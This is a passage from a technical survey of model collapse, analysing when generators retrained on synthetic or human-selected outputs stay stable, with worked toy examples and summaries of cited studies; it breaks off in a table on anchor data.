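The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1, but the proof gives 1/2. If the model can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition allows up to one synthetic image for every two real ones. If Lε/α is 0.5, it allows up to one for every three.

Perdomo and colleagues needed strong convexity everywhere to prove convergence for predictors. Bertrand and colleagues rely on curvature only near θ*, which is a more plausible assumption for a neural network, but their guarantee is weaker because it covers only starting points within some unspecified distance of θ*. They also leave open whether their condition is necessary.

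### The exact multipliers

Bertrand and colleagues derive a formula for the Jacobian and bound its size. The same formula also gives the exact multipliers needed for the linear test, although their paper doesn't derive them.

Write A for the curvature of the loss on real data at θ*, and F for the curvature of the loss on the model's own samples, which statisticians call the Fisher information. Both are matrices, or plain numbers if the model has one parameter. If the current model deviates from θ* by a small x, its successor deviates by some x', and at the successor the slope of the whole objective is zero. Compared with θ*, the slope on real data has changed by −Ax'. The slope on synthetic data has changed by −Fx' because the parameters being fitted are different, and by +Fx because the samples are different. (The two changes have to cancel when x' = x, since every model is the best fit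 to its own samples.) So

−Ax' + λ(Fx − Fx') = 0, which gives x' = λ(A + λF)⁻¹Fx.

The implicit function theorem justifies the step from slopes to a smooth retraining map, because A + λF is invertible. The Jacobian is therefore J = λ(A + λF)⁻¹F. Now take a direction v in which Fv = μAv, so that μ is an eigenvalue of A⁻¹F. Then (A + λF)v = (1 + λμ)Av and λFv = λμAv, so the multiplier in that direction is

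λμ/(1 + λμ).

Fisher information is never negative, and A is positive definite by assumption. Every μ is therefore at least zero, so every multiplier is at least zero and less than one, however large λ is. If the model can match the data perfectly, then A = F, every μ is 1, and every multiplier equals the share of synthetic data, λ/(1 + λ).

The theorem is stricter because its proof expands the Jacobian as an alternating series and then adds up the absolute values of the terms. With μ = 1 and λ = 1/2, the series is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − …, which sums to 1/3. The absolute values sum to 1, so the proof stops working there.

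A toy generator makes it possible to check the formula by counting. Suppose 90 per cent of real images show dogs, 6 per cent cats and 4 per cent birds. The generator always draws dogs half the time and can adjust only θ, the share of cats among its other images. The best fit is θ = 0.6. Dogs carry no information about θ, so 10 of every 100 real images are informative, against 50 of every 100 synthetic ones, and μ = 5. With λ = 1, the refit sets θ to the share of cats among 60 informative images:

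θ' = (6 + 50θ)/60.

The multiplier is 50/60, which agrees with 5/(1 + 5). With ten synthetic images for every real one, it is 500/510, or about 0.98, and the loop still returns to 0.6.

Ordinary distance from θ* can still grow temporarily, because J need not be symmetric, but near θ* the excess loss on real data, ½xᵀAx, falls every round. The assumption that A is positive definite is restrictive, since neural networks have parameter changes that don't affect the fit. If such a change doesn't affect the generated images either, the model can drift along it harmlessly.

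With unlimited data and perfect training, the linear test predicts stability for any finite amount of synthetic data. The multipliers reach one only in the limit where all the data is synthetic.

### What the loop does to recurring errors

A fault that shifts the model's parameters by the same amount every round moves the fixed point by that amount times 1/(1 − multiplier), a factor that here equals 1 + λμ. Suppose the toy generator's sampler has a fault that makes it draw cats two percentage points too often among the non-dogs. With λ = 1, the refit becomes θ' = (6 + 50(θ + 0.02))/60, which settles at θ = 0.70. The sampler adds its two points to that, so the cat share among the non-dogs in the output is 0.72 instead of 0.60, an error of twelve points.

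Errors in the real data have a different effect. If someone mislabels the real images so that 7 per cent appear to be cats and 3 per cent birds, θ settles at 0.7, the same value that a single fit to those images would give. Retraining on synthetic data only delays this shift. The first round moves θ from 0.6 to about 0.617, so a developer who checked for damage after that round would see a sixth of it.

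### Results on real images

Bertrand and colleagues ran the retraining loop on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and FFHQ-64, which has 70,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels. Their main model was EDM, a diffusion model that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In each round they generated new images, added a fraction λ of them to the real data, and fine-tuned the model for the equivalent of 20 passes through the real dataset. They measured image quality mainly by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

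On CIFAR-10, EDM stayed stable for every λ from 0 to 1. On FFHQ-64, it stayed stable only for λ below about 0.5, and with more synthetic data the FID could diverge. Training on synthetic data alone led to divergence on both datasets. Even in stable runs, EDM's precision (roughly, the share of generated images that resemble real ones) fell over the rounds, while its recall (how much of the variety in the real data it covers) rose.

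The match between the FFHQ-64 threshold and the theorem's, both near one half, is probably a coincidence rather than a confirmation of the theorem. The theorem's 1/2 marks the point where a bound stops being useful, and the exact multiplier at λ = 0.5 with μ = 1 is only 1/3. The CIFAR-10 runs also passed 1/2 without apparent divergence. The exact calculation therefore predicts stability where the FFHQ-64 runs appeared to diverge, so some idealisation behind the calculation must fail on real images.

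### Bounded noise around a stable point

One candidate is the assumption of unlimited data. Bertrand and colleagues prove a second theorem for finite samples. They assume that each refit lands within some error e of the ideal refit, where e consists of a fixed optimisation error plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n for n training images. If the ideal loop shrinks deviations by a factor ρ < 1 each round, then with high probability the distance from θ* after t rounds is at most

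e(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ) + ρᵗ × (initial distance).

The sum never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), so the model stays in a neighbourhood of θ* instead of converging to it. (The error e also contains a term that grows with the number of rounds, but only like the square root of a logarithm.)

This bound allows for the worst case, in which every round errs in the same direction. Sampling noise is milder because it partly cancels. Suppose a deviation has multiplier ν and each round adds independent noise with variance s². Once the loop has settled, the variance V of the deviation satisfies V = ν²V + s², so

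V = s²/(1 − ν²).

The table compares the two kinds of error for several values of λμ.

| λμ | Multiplier | Long-run effect of the same error every round | Typical long-run effect of independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 times one error | 1.06 times one error |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 times | 7.1 times |

If the toy generator trains on 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images each round, the random choice of synthetic images keeps θ fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. These fluctuations don't grow, and noise would cause divergence only if it pushed the model out of its basin of attraction.

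Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, find a similar law for whole distributions. They use fresh real images every round and measure the network's error in estimating the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. When these errors are small, the divergence from the real data is a weighted sum of past errors, up to constants and a bias term. If a share r of each round's data is real, an error made m rounds ago has weight (1 − r)²ᵐ. The same discounting produces s²/(1 − ν²), with ν = 1 − r, the multiplier that the exact calculation gives for μ = 1.

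The divergence can't vanish if the errors persist, but it stays bounded if their squares add up to a finite total. In a test on a ten-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, samples had scattered widely after twenty rounds with 10 per cent real data, spread moderately with 50 per cent, and remained stable with 90 per cent.

### A sampler that stops too early

The assumption that training and sampling are perfect is a more promising candidate. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) considers a case with perfect learning and unlimited data, but with one realistic flaw in the sampler. Diffusion samplers stop slightly before removing all the noise because the last part of the process is numerically unstable, so every generated image keeps a little noise. The next model learns to reproduce that noise, and its sampler adds more.

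They prove that the loop converges geometrically to a unique fixed point, and that this point differs from the real distribution unless the real data are pure Gaussian noise. If a share r of each round's data is real, a share r of the final output has one round of extra noise, a share r(1 − r) has two rounds, and so on.

Retraining erodes the fine structure of a distribution most. The analysis splits the distribution into components, from coarse ones such as the mean to fine ones such as separate clusters. If one round removes 1 per cent of a component of degree one, it removes 9.6 per cent of a component of degree ten. With 10 per cent real data, the fixed point lacks about 9 per cent of the degree-one component and 51 per cent of the degree-ten component. When the loss per round is small, the loop multiplies it by about 1/r, where r is the share of real data. This factor equals 1 + λ, the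 magnification from the exact calculation with μ = 1.

Khelifa and colleagues also show that the compounding disappears in the long run if the developer moves the stopping point towards zero each round. This reduces the error at its source, which works even though the loop was already stable.

This is good evidence that a recurring error explains part of the gap between the ideal calculation and real generators. But such an error doesn't explain why FFHQ-64 should have a threshold. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increases the predicted magnification from 1.5 to 2, which would make the images somewhat worse but wouldn't make them diverge.

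Some of the apparent divergence could be slow convergence. With μ = 1, λ = 1 and complete refitting, a deviation falls below 1 per cent of its initial size within seven rounds. But if 20 passes of fine-tuning take the model only a tenth of the way to the new best fit, the multiplier is 0.95, and more than a third of the initial deviation remains after twenty rounds. An FID curve that stopped there would appear to be climbing indefinitely.

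A true instability would require synthetic images that exaggerate the model's deviations. If a model that is off by x generates images that are off by cx, the multiplier becomes cλμ/(1 + λμ). With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, c would have to be 3 for the multiplier to reach one. Bertrand and colleagues did not measure anything like c, so their results can't distinguish a true instability from a distant fixed point. Running two slightly different models through the same procedure could. Any constant push cancels out of the difference between them, so near the fixed point only the multipliers determine how that difference shrinks or grows. Sampling noise would blur the comparison, so it would take several pairs.

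### Sensitivity to a single real image

*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" in yet another sense. It calls a generator recursively stable if changing one example in the original real dataset has little effect on the generator's output after many rounds. The real dataset is used in every round, so the changed example is too. Recursive stability is therefore closer to a measure of how far a repeated disturbance shifts the loop than of whether the loop recovers from a single one.

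Their main theorem bounds how much worse a learner performs on real data than its score on the mixed training data suggests. One term in the bound is the error that each round adds to the distribution, multiplied by

(1 − (1 − r)ⁱ)/r

after i rounds with a real share r. This is the sum of a geometric series, and it equals the accumulated effect of a constant push with multiplier 1 − r. With 10 per cent real data, the factor is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. As the real share goes to zero, it approaches i, so the bound grows linearly with the number of rounds.

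Fu and colleagues conclude that a constant share of real data prevents collapse if the generator is recursively stable. They then prove recursive stability for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in a setting where the model's parameters are not updated. The transformer labels new inputs using examples in its prompt, and these labels become part of the next prompt.

The share of real data that this proof requires doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but it can be very close to one. For a transformer with L layers, it is about 1 − B⁻ᴸ, where B = (1 + 2w)e²ʷ and w limits the size of the attention weights. With six layers and w = 0.1, real data must make up about 90 per cent of the mix. If w rises to 1, the synthetic share must be below one in a hundred million. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show that a transformer with less real data would fail, but the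 theorem offers little practical reassurance for models with large weights.

### Networks of generators

Generators also train on one another's output. If all the models in a network have the same design, the same real data and the same λ, the exact calculation for a single model extends to the network. Let W be the matrix whose rows give the fractions of each model's synthetic data that come from each other model. Every multiplier of the network is an eigenvalue of W times some λμ/(1 + λμ). The entries of W are non-negative and each row sums to one, so no eigenvalue exceeds one in absolute value. One eigenvalue equals one, and it corresponds to all the models deviating in the same way. The spectral radius is therefore the same as for a single model, and who trains on whom can affect it only if the models differ.

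The comparison matrix that Wei and colleagues use to bound the spectral radius allows for such differences. Its entry for models i and j is βᵢwᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from j, and

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ/(αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)).

Here Mᵢ measures how strongly a change in a supplier's parameters affects the slope that model i trains on. εᵢ is now the largest distance between model i's real data and the output of any of its suppliers, and the other symbols mean the same as before. For a single model, a version of this argument guarantees stability if λ < α/(2Lε). That limit goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero, in agreement with the exact calculation, while the limit from Bertrand and colleagues stays at 1/2.

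The comparison matrix can also be used to check feedback cycles, in which each model trains on the output of the one before. If the product of the matrix entries along any cycle is one or more, the matrix's spectral radius is at least one and the guarantee fails, although the network may still be stable. A cycle with entries of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7 has a product of 0.84, so it doesn't rule out the guarantee on its own, even though one link amplifies errors. If all the links in a cycle are equally strong, its length doesn't affect whether the product reaches one.

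Wei and colleagues checked the bound on a linear toy network of four models, one of which passes on its deviations magnified by 1.8.

| Network | Spectral radius with half synthetic data | Bound from the comparison matrix | Synthetic share at which the loop becomes unstable | Synthetic share up to which the bound guarantees stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated models | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
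| Weak ring | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Strong ring | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.860 | 0.742 |
| Fully connected | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.556 |

The measured convergence rates matched the exact spectral radii to three decimal places. Isolation is the worst arrangement here because the faulty model trains only on its own output. In the fully connected network, every model takes a quarter of its synthetic data from each of the four, which dilutes the fault to an average magnification of 1.2. The bound doesn't reflect this dilution because it assumes that all of a model's sources are as bad as the worst one. The instability comes entirely from the factor of 1.8, which Wei and colleagues put in by hand. Without it, no multiplier in any of the four networks could exceed the synthetic share.

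They then tried the same four arrangements on CIFAR-10 with two diffusion models and two flow-matching models, a related type of generator. FID got worse for every model as the share of synthetic data rose. This fits the theory, but it would also happen in a stable loop that magnifies recurring errors.

The effect of cycle length was less expected. On CIFAR-10, the network with shorter cycles degraded less than the strong ring, but in experiments on two-dimensional Gaussian data, short cycles could make degradation worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on which models are on the strongest cycles. Their Gaussian experiments offer some support. The least stable of the four models was a GAN, a generator that learns to fool a second network trained to spot fakes. When the GAN was on the strong cycles, all four models got worse. But the matrix entries are known only for the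 toy network, so nobody has checked whether the cycles with the largest products caused the degradation.

Averaging dilutes a faulty model's errors, but it also reduces the differences between models that are meant to differ, as in the two-model example in the first section. For a symmetric network of models that reproduce their training mixtures exactly, Wei and colleagues bound the variance between the models' average outputs at the fixed point. If the network is fully connected and λ = 1, this variance is at most a quarter of the variance between the models' real datasets. Isolated models should keep all of the variance between their datasets. In the experiments, however, the isolated models' measured diversity partly reflected instability, because each model degraded in its own way, so high diversity does not prove that the models have kept to their own data.

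## Models retrained only on their own samples

Real images pull an image generator back towards the best fit, even when they make up a small share of each round's data. Without them, nothing does. Suppose a developer trains a model on real data, draws samples from it, trains the next model on those samples alone, and repeats. With unlimited samples and perfect training, each model reproduces the one before. The retraining map is simply

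G(θ) = θ.

Every model is then a fixed point, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and every multiplier is exactly one, so the linear test is inconclusive. In x' = x − x³ the cubic term determined stability, but this map has no higher-order terms. The outcome therefore depends on factors the idealisation leaves out, especially the noise in a finite sample.

Researchers call the resulting damage "model collapse". *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) traces the systematic study of it to Shumailov and colleagues, who in 2023 retrained several kinds of generator on their own output. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which it blurs distinct parts of the data together until its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators that year, which they named Model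 Autophagy Disorder, or MAD (autophagy means self-consumption).

The early result for language models was milder than these names suggest. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on its own text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the model's perplexity on real text first rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

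### The Gaussian loop

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses the simplest version of the loop, in which the model is a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose first that its variance is known to be 1. Each round draws n samples from the current model and uses their average as the next model's mean. This average differs from the current mean by a random error with variance 1/n, so the estimated mean follows a random walk. After T rounds, its squared distance from the true mean averages T/n. With n = 100, the typical error after 100 rounds is about 1, as large as the standard deviation of the data.

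The variance behaves less intuitively. Suppose now that the mean is known and each round estimates only the variance. Each round multiplies the model's variance by a random factor C, the average of n squared draws from a standard normal distribution. C averages 1 and has variance 2/n. If the real data have variance σ², then after T rounds:

- The average variance over many runs is still σ².
- The mean squared error of the variance is ((1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1)σ⁴, which grows without limit.
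- The variance tends to zero in probability, which means that the chance of finding it above any fixed positive value goes to zero.

With n = 100, T = 100 and σ = 1, the average variance is 1 but the median is only about 0.37, and the mean squared error is about 6.2.

A simpler loop shows how all three can hold at once. Suppose a coin toss decides each round whether the variance rises by half or falls by half. The average factor is 1, so the average variance over all runs never changes. But a rise and a fall together multiply the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after twenty rounds a run with ten of each has about 0.056 of its original variance left. About one run in a million rises all twenty times and ends with more than 3,000 times its original variance. Runs with many more rises than falls are rare, but they are large enough to keep the average from falling. Squaring the variance gives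 these runs more weight, so the average squared variance grows by 25 per cent a round.

In the Gaussian loop, the logarithm of C averages about −1/n. These logarithms add up from round to round, so over many rounds T, the variance in a typical run decays roughly like e^(−T/n). After 100 rounds with n = 100, about 8 per cent of runs account for half of the average variance, and about one run in 400 accounts for half of the average squared variance.

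Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100. The variance was 0.05 or less in about 10 per cent of runs after 100 rounds, and in more than 70 per cent after 500. The largest variance after 500 rounds exceeded 10,000, and that single run contributed at least 10,000 to the simulated mean squared error of over 12,000. The formula gives an error of about 20,000, so even 10,000 runs included too few extreme ones.

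When the loop estimates both the mean and the variance, the shrinking variance slows the random walk, because each step is proportional to the model's current standard deviation. In a typical run, the estimated mean therefore stops moving. In the limit of large sample size n, half of all runs stop more than about 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean. A larger sample doesn't reduce that distance, but it increases the number of rounds needed to reach it in proportion to n.

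### Stable on average, in mean square, or along a typical run

A collapsed model has zero variance. Near that state, each round of retraining turns a deviation x into x' = Cx, with a new random C each round. Whether the deviation dies out depends on how it is measured.

| Kind of stability | What has to shrink to zero | Condition on C | Value in the Gaussian loop, n = 100 | Is zero variance stable? |
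|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | The average of x over all runs | Average of C below 1 in absolute value | 1 | No, neutral |
| In mean square | The average of x² over all runs | Average of C² below 1 | 1.02 | No |
| Along a typical run | x itself, with probability one | Average of log \|C\| below 0 | about −0.01 | Yes |

If C is not random, all three conditions reduce to |C| < 1, which is the linear test. The conditions differ when C is random, and stability in mean square then implies the other two. Analyses of noisy gradient descent often use mean-square stability.

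Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run matters most for language models, because a developer goes through the retraining loop once and never sees the average over thousands of runs. That seems right for predicting what one developer will observe, but someone worried about rare, extreme drift has more reason to look at the mean square.

### Why the loop ends at a single point

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that collapse occurs for very general data, not only data that follow a bell curve, assuming that each model reproduces its training sample exactly.

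In the toy generator from the previous section, 60 per cent of the images that don't show dogs show cats and 40 per cent show birds. Suppose each round draws n such images from the current model and sets the next model's cat share to the share in that sample. The expected next share always equals the current one, which makes the sequence of shares a martingale. Because the share also stays between 0 and 1, it must converge with probability one. It can't settle at 0.6, because the next sample might contain 57 or 64 per cent cats. It can settle only at 0 or 1, where resampling changes nothing. Since its expected value stays at 0.6, 60 per cent of runs end with only cats and 40 per cent with only birds.

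Borkar applies the same argument to the averages of many bounded functions of the data, enough to determine the whole distribution. The distribution therefore converges. Its limit has to be concentrated on a single random point, because resampling would keep changing any more varied distribution.

The result changes if each sample has any probability a > 0 of coming from the real source. The average distribution over all runs then moves a fraction a of the way to the real one every round, so its deviation is multiplied by 1 − a each time and shrinks to zero. An individual run keeps fluctuating, but its long-run average is the real distribution. Borkar calls this degeneration, to distinguish it from collapse.

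The fluctuations can be very large, and the theorem doesn't give their size. If the toy generator trains on 100 images of cats and birds per round, the long-run standard deviation of the cat share is 0.05 when all the images are real, 0.11 when a tenth are, and 0.28 when only one in a hundred is. In the last case the share varies over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The average over many such runs would still be 0.6, so it wouldn't reveal these fluctuations.

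### Larger samples

Since the loop moves only because samples are finite, larger samples slow it down. If round t of the random walk uses c_t times the original n samples, the squared error in the long run averages

(1/n)(1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/c₃ + …).

This sum is infinite if the sample size stays constant or grows in proportion to t. If the sample size grows like t^1.1, the sum is finite and the error stays below about 12/n. Xu and colleagues prove that any power of t above 1 is enough for a broad class of unbiased estimators. But by round 2,000, a sample that grows like t^1.1 is more than 4,000 times its original size.

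The sample size must grow even faster if the estimator has a recurring bias, because random errors partly cancel across rounds while biased ones add up. Xu and colleagues compare two estimators with the same expected squared error in a single round. One averages 100 samples, and the other averages 200 and adds a constant of about 0.07. After 100 rounds, the typical error is about 1 for the unbiased estimator and 7 for the biased one. If the bias shrinks only like 1/√n, the sample size has to grow faster than t². If the bias doesn't shrink with n, no schedule of sample sizes prevents collapse.

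### Keeping the old data

*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares three training designs. In "replace", each model trains only on its predecessor's samples. In "accumulate", each model trains on the original real data and all synthetic data produced so far. In "accumulate-subsample", the pool also grows, but each model trains on a fixed-size random subset, since a developer may not have enough compute to train on the whole pool as it grows.

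For a bell curve with n new samples per round, they prove that the average variance under accumulation converges to

σ² × sin(π/√n)/(π/√n).

With n = 100 this is 98.4 per cent of the true variance, and with n = 10 it is 84 per cent. The squared error of the mean converges to the remainder of the true variance, which is 0.016σ² for n = 100. A single fit to the 100 real samples would have a squared error of 0.01σ², so endless retraining makes the squared error only about 1.6 times as large.

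They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from a set of instructions and answers. Over ten rounds, the loss on real test data rose when each round replaced the data, but not when the data accumulated. Accumulate-subsample produced a loss between the other two in all five settings they tried, from bell curves to language models pretrained on children's stories, and that loss usually levelled off.

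In a separate experiment with one round of fine-tuning, adding synthetic examples helped slightly when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more than that, adding them almost always made the model worse.

When samples accumulate, the newest batch is only about 1/t of the pool by round t, so its sampling noise moves the model about 1/t as much as it would under replacement. These steps shrink fast enough that their total variance stays finite. But the multiplier is still one, so accumulation, unlike adding anchor data in every round, does not shrink past errors, including any in the first fit.

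A recurring fault therefore still builds up, though far more slowly. If the sampler adds 0.01 to the mean every round, the error after 100 rounds is 1.0 under replacement and about 0.04 under accumulation. The error under accumulation grows logarithmically, so it has no upper limit, but it takes more than 30,000 rounds to reach 0.1.

In practice, new real data also arrive, usually without labels that distinguish them from synthetic data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this case for bell curves. If a share r of each new batch is real and all batches are equally large, round t multiplies the expected deviation of the mean by about 1 − r/t. Each multiplier is below one, but the multipliers approach one over time. Their product, and with it the expected deviation, goes to zero exactly when the sum of r/t over all rounds is infinite.

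Any constant share of real data satisfies this condition, and so does a share that falls like 1/log t. But a share that falls like 1/√t leaves a permanent error, even though every round passes the linear test. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

However, convergence slows sharply when more than half of each batch is synthetic. Below half, the error falls about as fast as with real data alone, up to a constant factor. To halve the squared error, the pool has to grow 32-fold if 90 per cent of new data is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵-fold if 99 per cent is. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. With a large synthetic share, its image quality stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory doesn't predict.

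### How often developers replace their data

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement a poor model of how companies train their largest systems. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, and the leading developers already hold large collections of text from before chatbots were common. Developers also filter their data for quality, which the experiments on collapse mostly leave out.

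They also argue that if a model simply reproduces the frequencies of D samples, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, reaching that point would take trillions of models.

This is a good argument against total collapse, but rare items disappear much sooner. Under the same assumptions, an item that occurs once in the real data has an 84 per cent chance of being gone after ten rounds, and one that occurs five times has a 42 per cent chance, however large D is. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many and how quickly.

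Other researchers are more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) holds that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent collapse, which seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer.

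Much of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error, while others count only error that grows without limit. When Alemohammad and colleagues retrained a face generator on accumulating data, its FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids it. In terms of the retraining map, Alemohammad and colleagues were describing the distance to the resting state, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues were describing whether the loop reaches one. The apparent contradiction over small proportions of real data may also come from differing definitions, because convergence that requires 10¹⁵ times as much data is of no use to a developer.

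The share of synthetic text among new data is hard to measure. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a survey in which 74.2 per cent of newly published web pages contained AI-generated material, but that figure would include a page with only one generated paragraph.

Experiments on pretraining suggest that how developers produce synthetic text matters as much as its share of the training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The training text included web pages that another model had rephrased and "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords and outlines. Models trained on rephrased text showed no degradation. At large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times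 faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on textbooks alone had a notably higher loss, and mixtures with textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict.

One plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps the content of a real document, while a textbook written from keywords gets most of its content from the model that wrote it. Rephrased text would then act partly as anchor data, even though a model wrote every sentence. Textbooks also differ more in style from the test data, which could explain some of the gap.

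*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case of rephrasing, in which the French company Pleias trained language models entirely on synthetic text that other models had generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. Its 600-million-parameter model was trained on far less text than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B, and scored 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones.

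The articles supply facts that don't depend on the current model, so this is not the closed loop of the theory, even though no real text entered the training data directly. But the articles don't determine how a question is phrased, and when the developers prompted one large model for questions, it produced only a narrow range of wordings and formats. They fixed this by drawing the type of question, the kind of user and the style at random with preset probabilities, so that these features no longer depended on what the generator tended to produce.

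Both projects show that synthetic text can be useful, but neither retrained a model on its own output over several generations. They don't measure whether a new error in one generation would shrink, persist or grow in the next.

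## Generators retrained on outputs that people select

People often choose among a model's outputs before any of them reach a training set. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns users' preferences as well as the patterns in Midjourney's output. Without selection, a loop with no real data is neutral, because each model reproduces the last one apart from sampling noise, and the linear test is inconclusive. Selection favours the same kinds of output in every round, so the test can be conclusive again.

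Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. In each round, the model generates K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. A reward r(x) measures how much people like an output x, and they pick candidate k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

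An output whose reward is 1 higher than a rival's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to win. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model's distribution is

p_next(x) = p(x) × H(x),

where H(x) is the average of K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + the rivals' total) over random sets of K − 1 rivals. H compares how often people pick x with how often the model generates it. It can't exceed K, because the most an output can do is win every contest it enters. With very many candidates, the rivals average out and the rule becomes

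p_next(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under p).

After t rounds, the model's probabilities equal the first model's multiplied by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a solution of the same form. In RLHF, a developer trains a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Selecting outputs for t rounds has the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t, even though nobody computes a reward. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with each round.

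They prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by its maximum, so the average stops rising only when e^r no longer varies. If the first model gives the top-rated outputs positive probability, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs, so variety remains only among outputs tied for the highest rating.

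Their experiments on CIFAR-10 ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes. Another reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. That reward does not specify a class, but the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more uneven. When two thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

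### A preference that is slightly wrong

The confidence reward is a mild misspecification: someone who wants clear pictures gets fewer kinds of picture. A case with only two outcomes makes the effect easy to calculate from the update rule, though neither Ferbach's paper nor its successors work it out. Suppose a model gives either a plain answer, which its designers intend, or a flattering one, which raters score δ higher. If u is the share of flattering answers and there are many candidates, then

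u' = u·e^δ / (1 − u + u·e^δ).

The ratio of flattering to plain answers is multiplied by e^δ every round. The intended state, u = 0, has multiplier e^δ and is unstable for every positive δ, while u = 1 has multiplier e^(−δ) and is stable. When δ = 0, every share is a fixed point, so an arbitrarily small error in the ratings determines where the loop ends up.

Instability alone doesn't determine how soon flattering answers become common. With δ = 0.01, raters who compare two answers directly choose the flattering one 50.25 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 160,000 comparisons. If one answer in a thousand is flattering at the start, the share needs about 690 rounds to reach one half, and after ten rounds it is still only 1.1 in a thousand. With δ = 1, raters choose flattery 73 per cent of the time, and the share reaches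 one half in seven rounds from the same start. Both loops are unstable under the linear test, but only the second would be a problem for a developer who retrains ten times.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham prove a general version for loops without anchor data. For any bound η on the error in the ratings, if the first model produces some outputs that fall below the top score by no more than η, then some error of size η sends the loop to a distribution that has no overlap with the one it would otherwise have reached. They call such loops unstable, although the loop converges with or without the error.

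A small error destabilises the intended state only if there is a near-tie. If raters really prefer plain answers by a margin of 0.5, an error of 0.01 leaves that state stable, with a multiplier of about 0.61. Image quality varies continuously, so some image will nearly always be almost as good as the best, but a short list of clearly different behaviours may not contain a near-tie.

### What anchor data changes

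Now let a fixed share α of each round's training data be anchor data, in which a share a of the answers are flattering. The loop becomes

u' = α·a + (1 − α)·u·e^δ / (1 − u + u·e^δ).

If the anchor data contain only plain answers (a = 0), the intended state is a fixed point with multiplier (1 − α)e^δ. This fixed point is stable when α exceeds 1 − e^(−δ), which is about δ when δ is small. A clean-data share of one per cent is therefore enough to counter a rating error of 0.01.

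An evenly split anchor (a = 0.5) is suitable when the designers want both outcomes equally often, such as arguments for either side of a question. The table gives the long-run share of the overrated outcome for δ = 0.01, which is the same for any starting mix that includes both outcomes.

| Anchor weight α | Anchor shows only the intended outcome | Anchor is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
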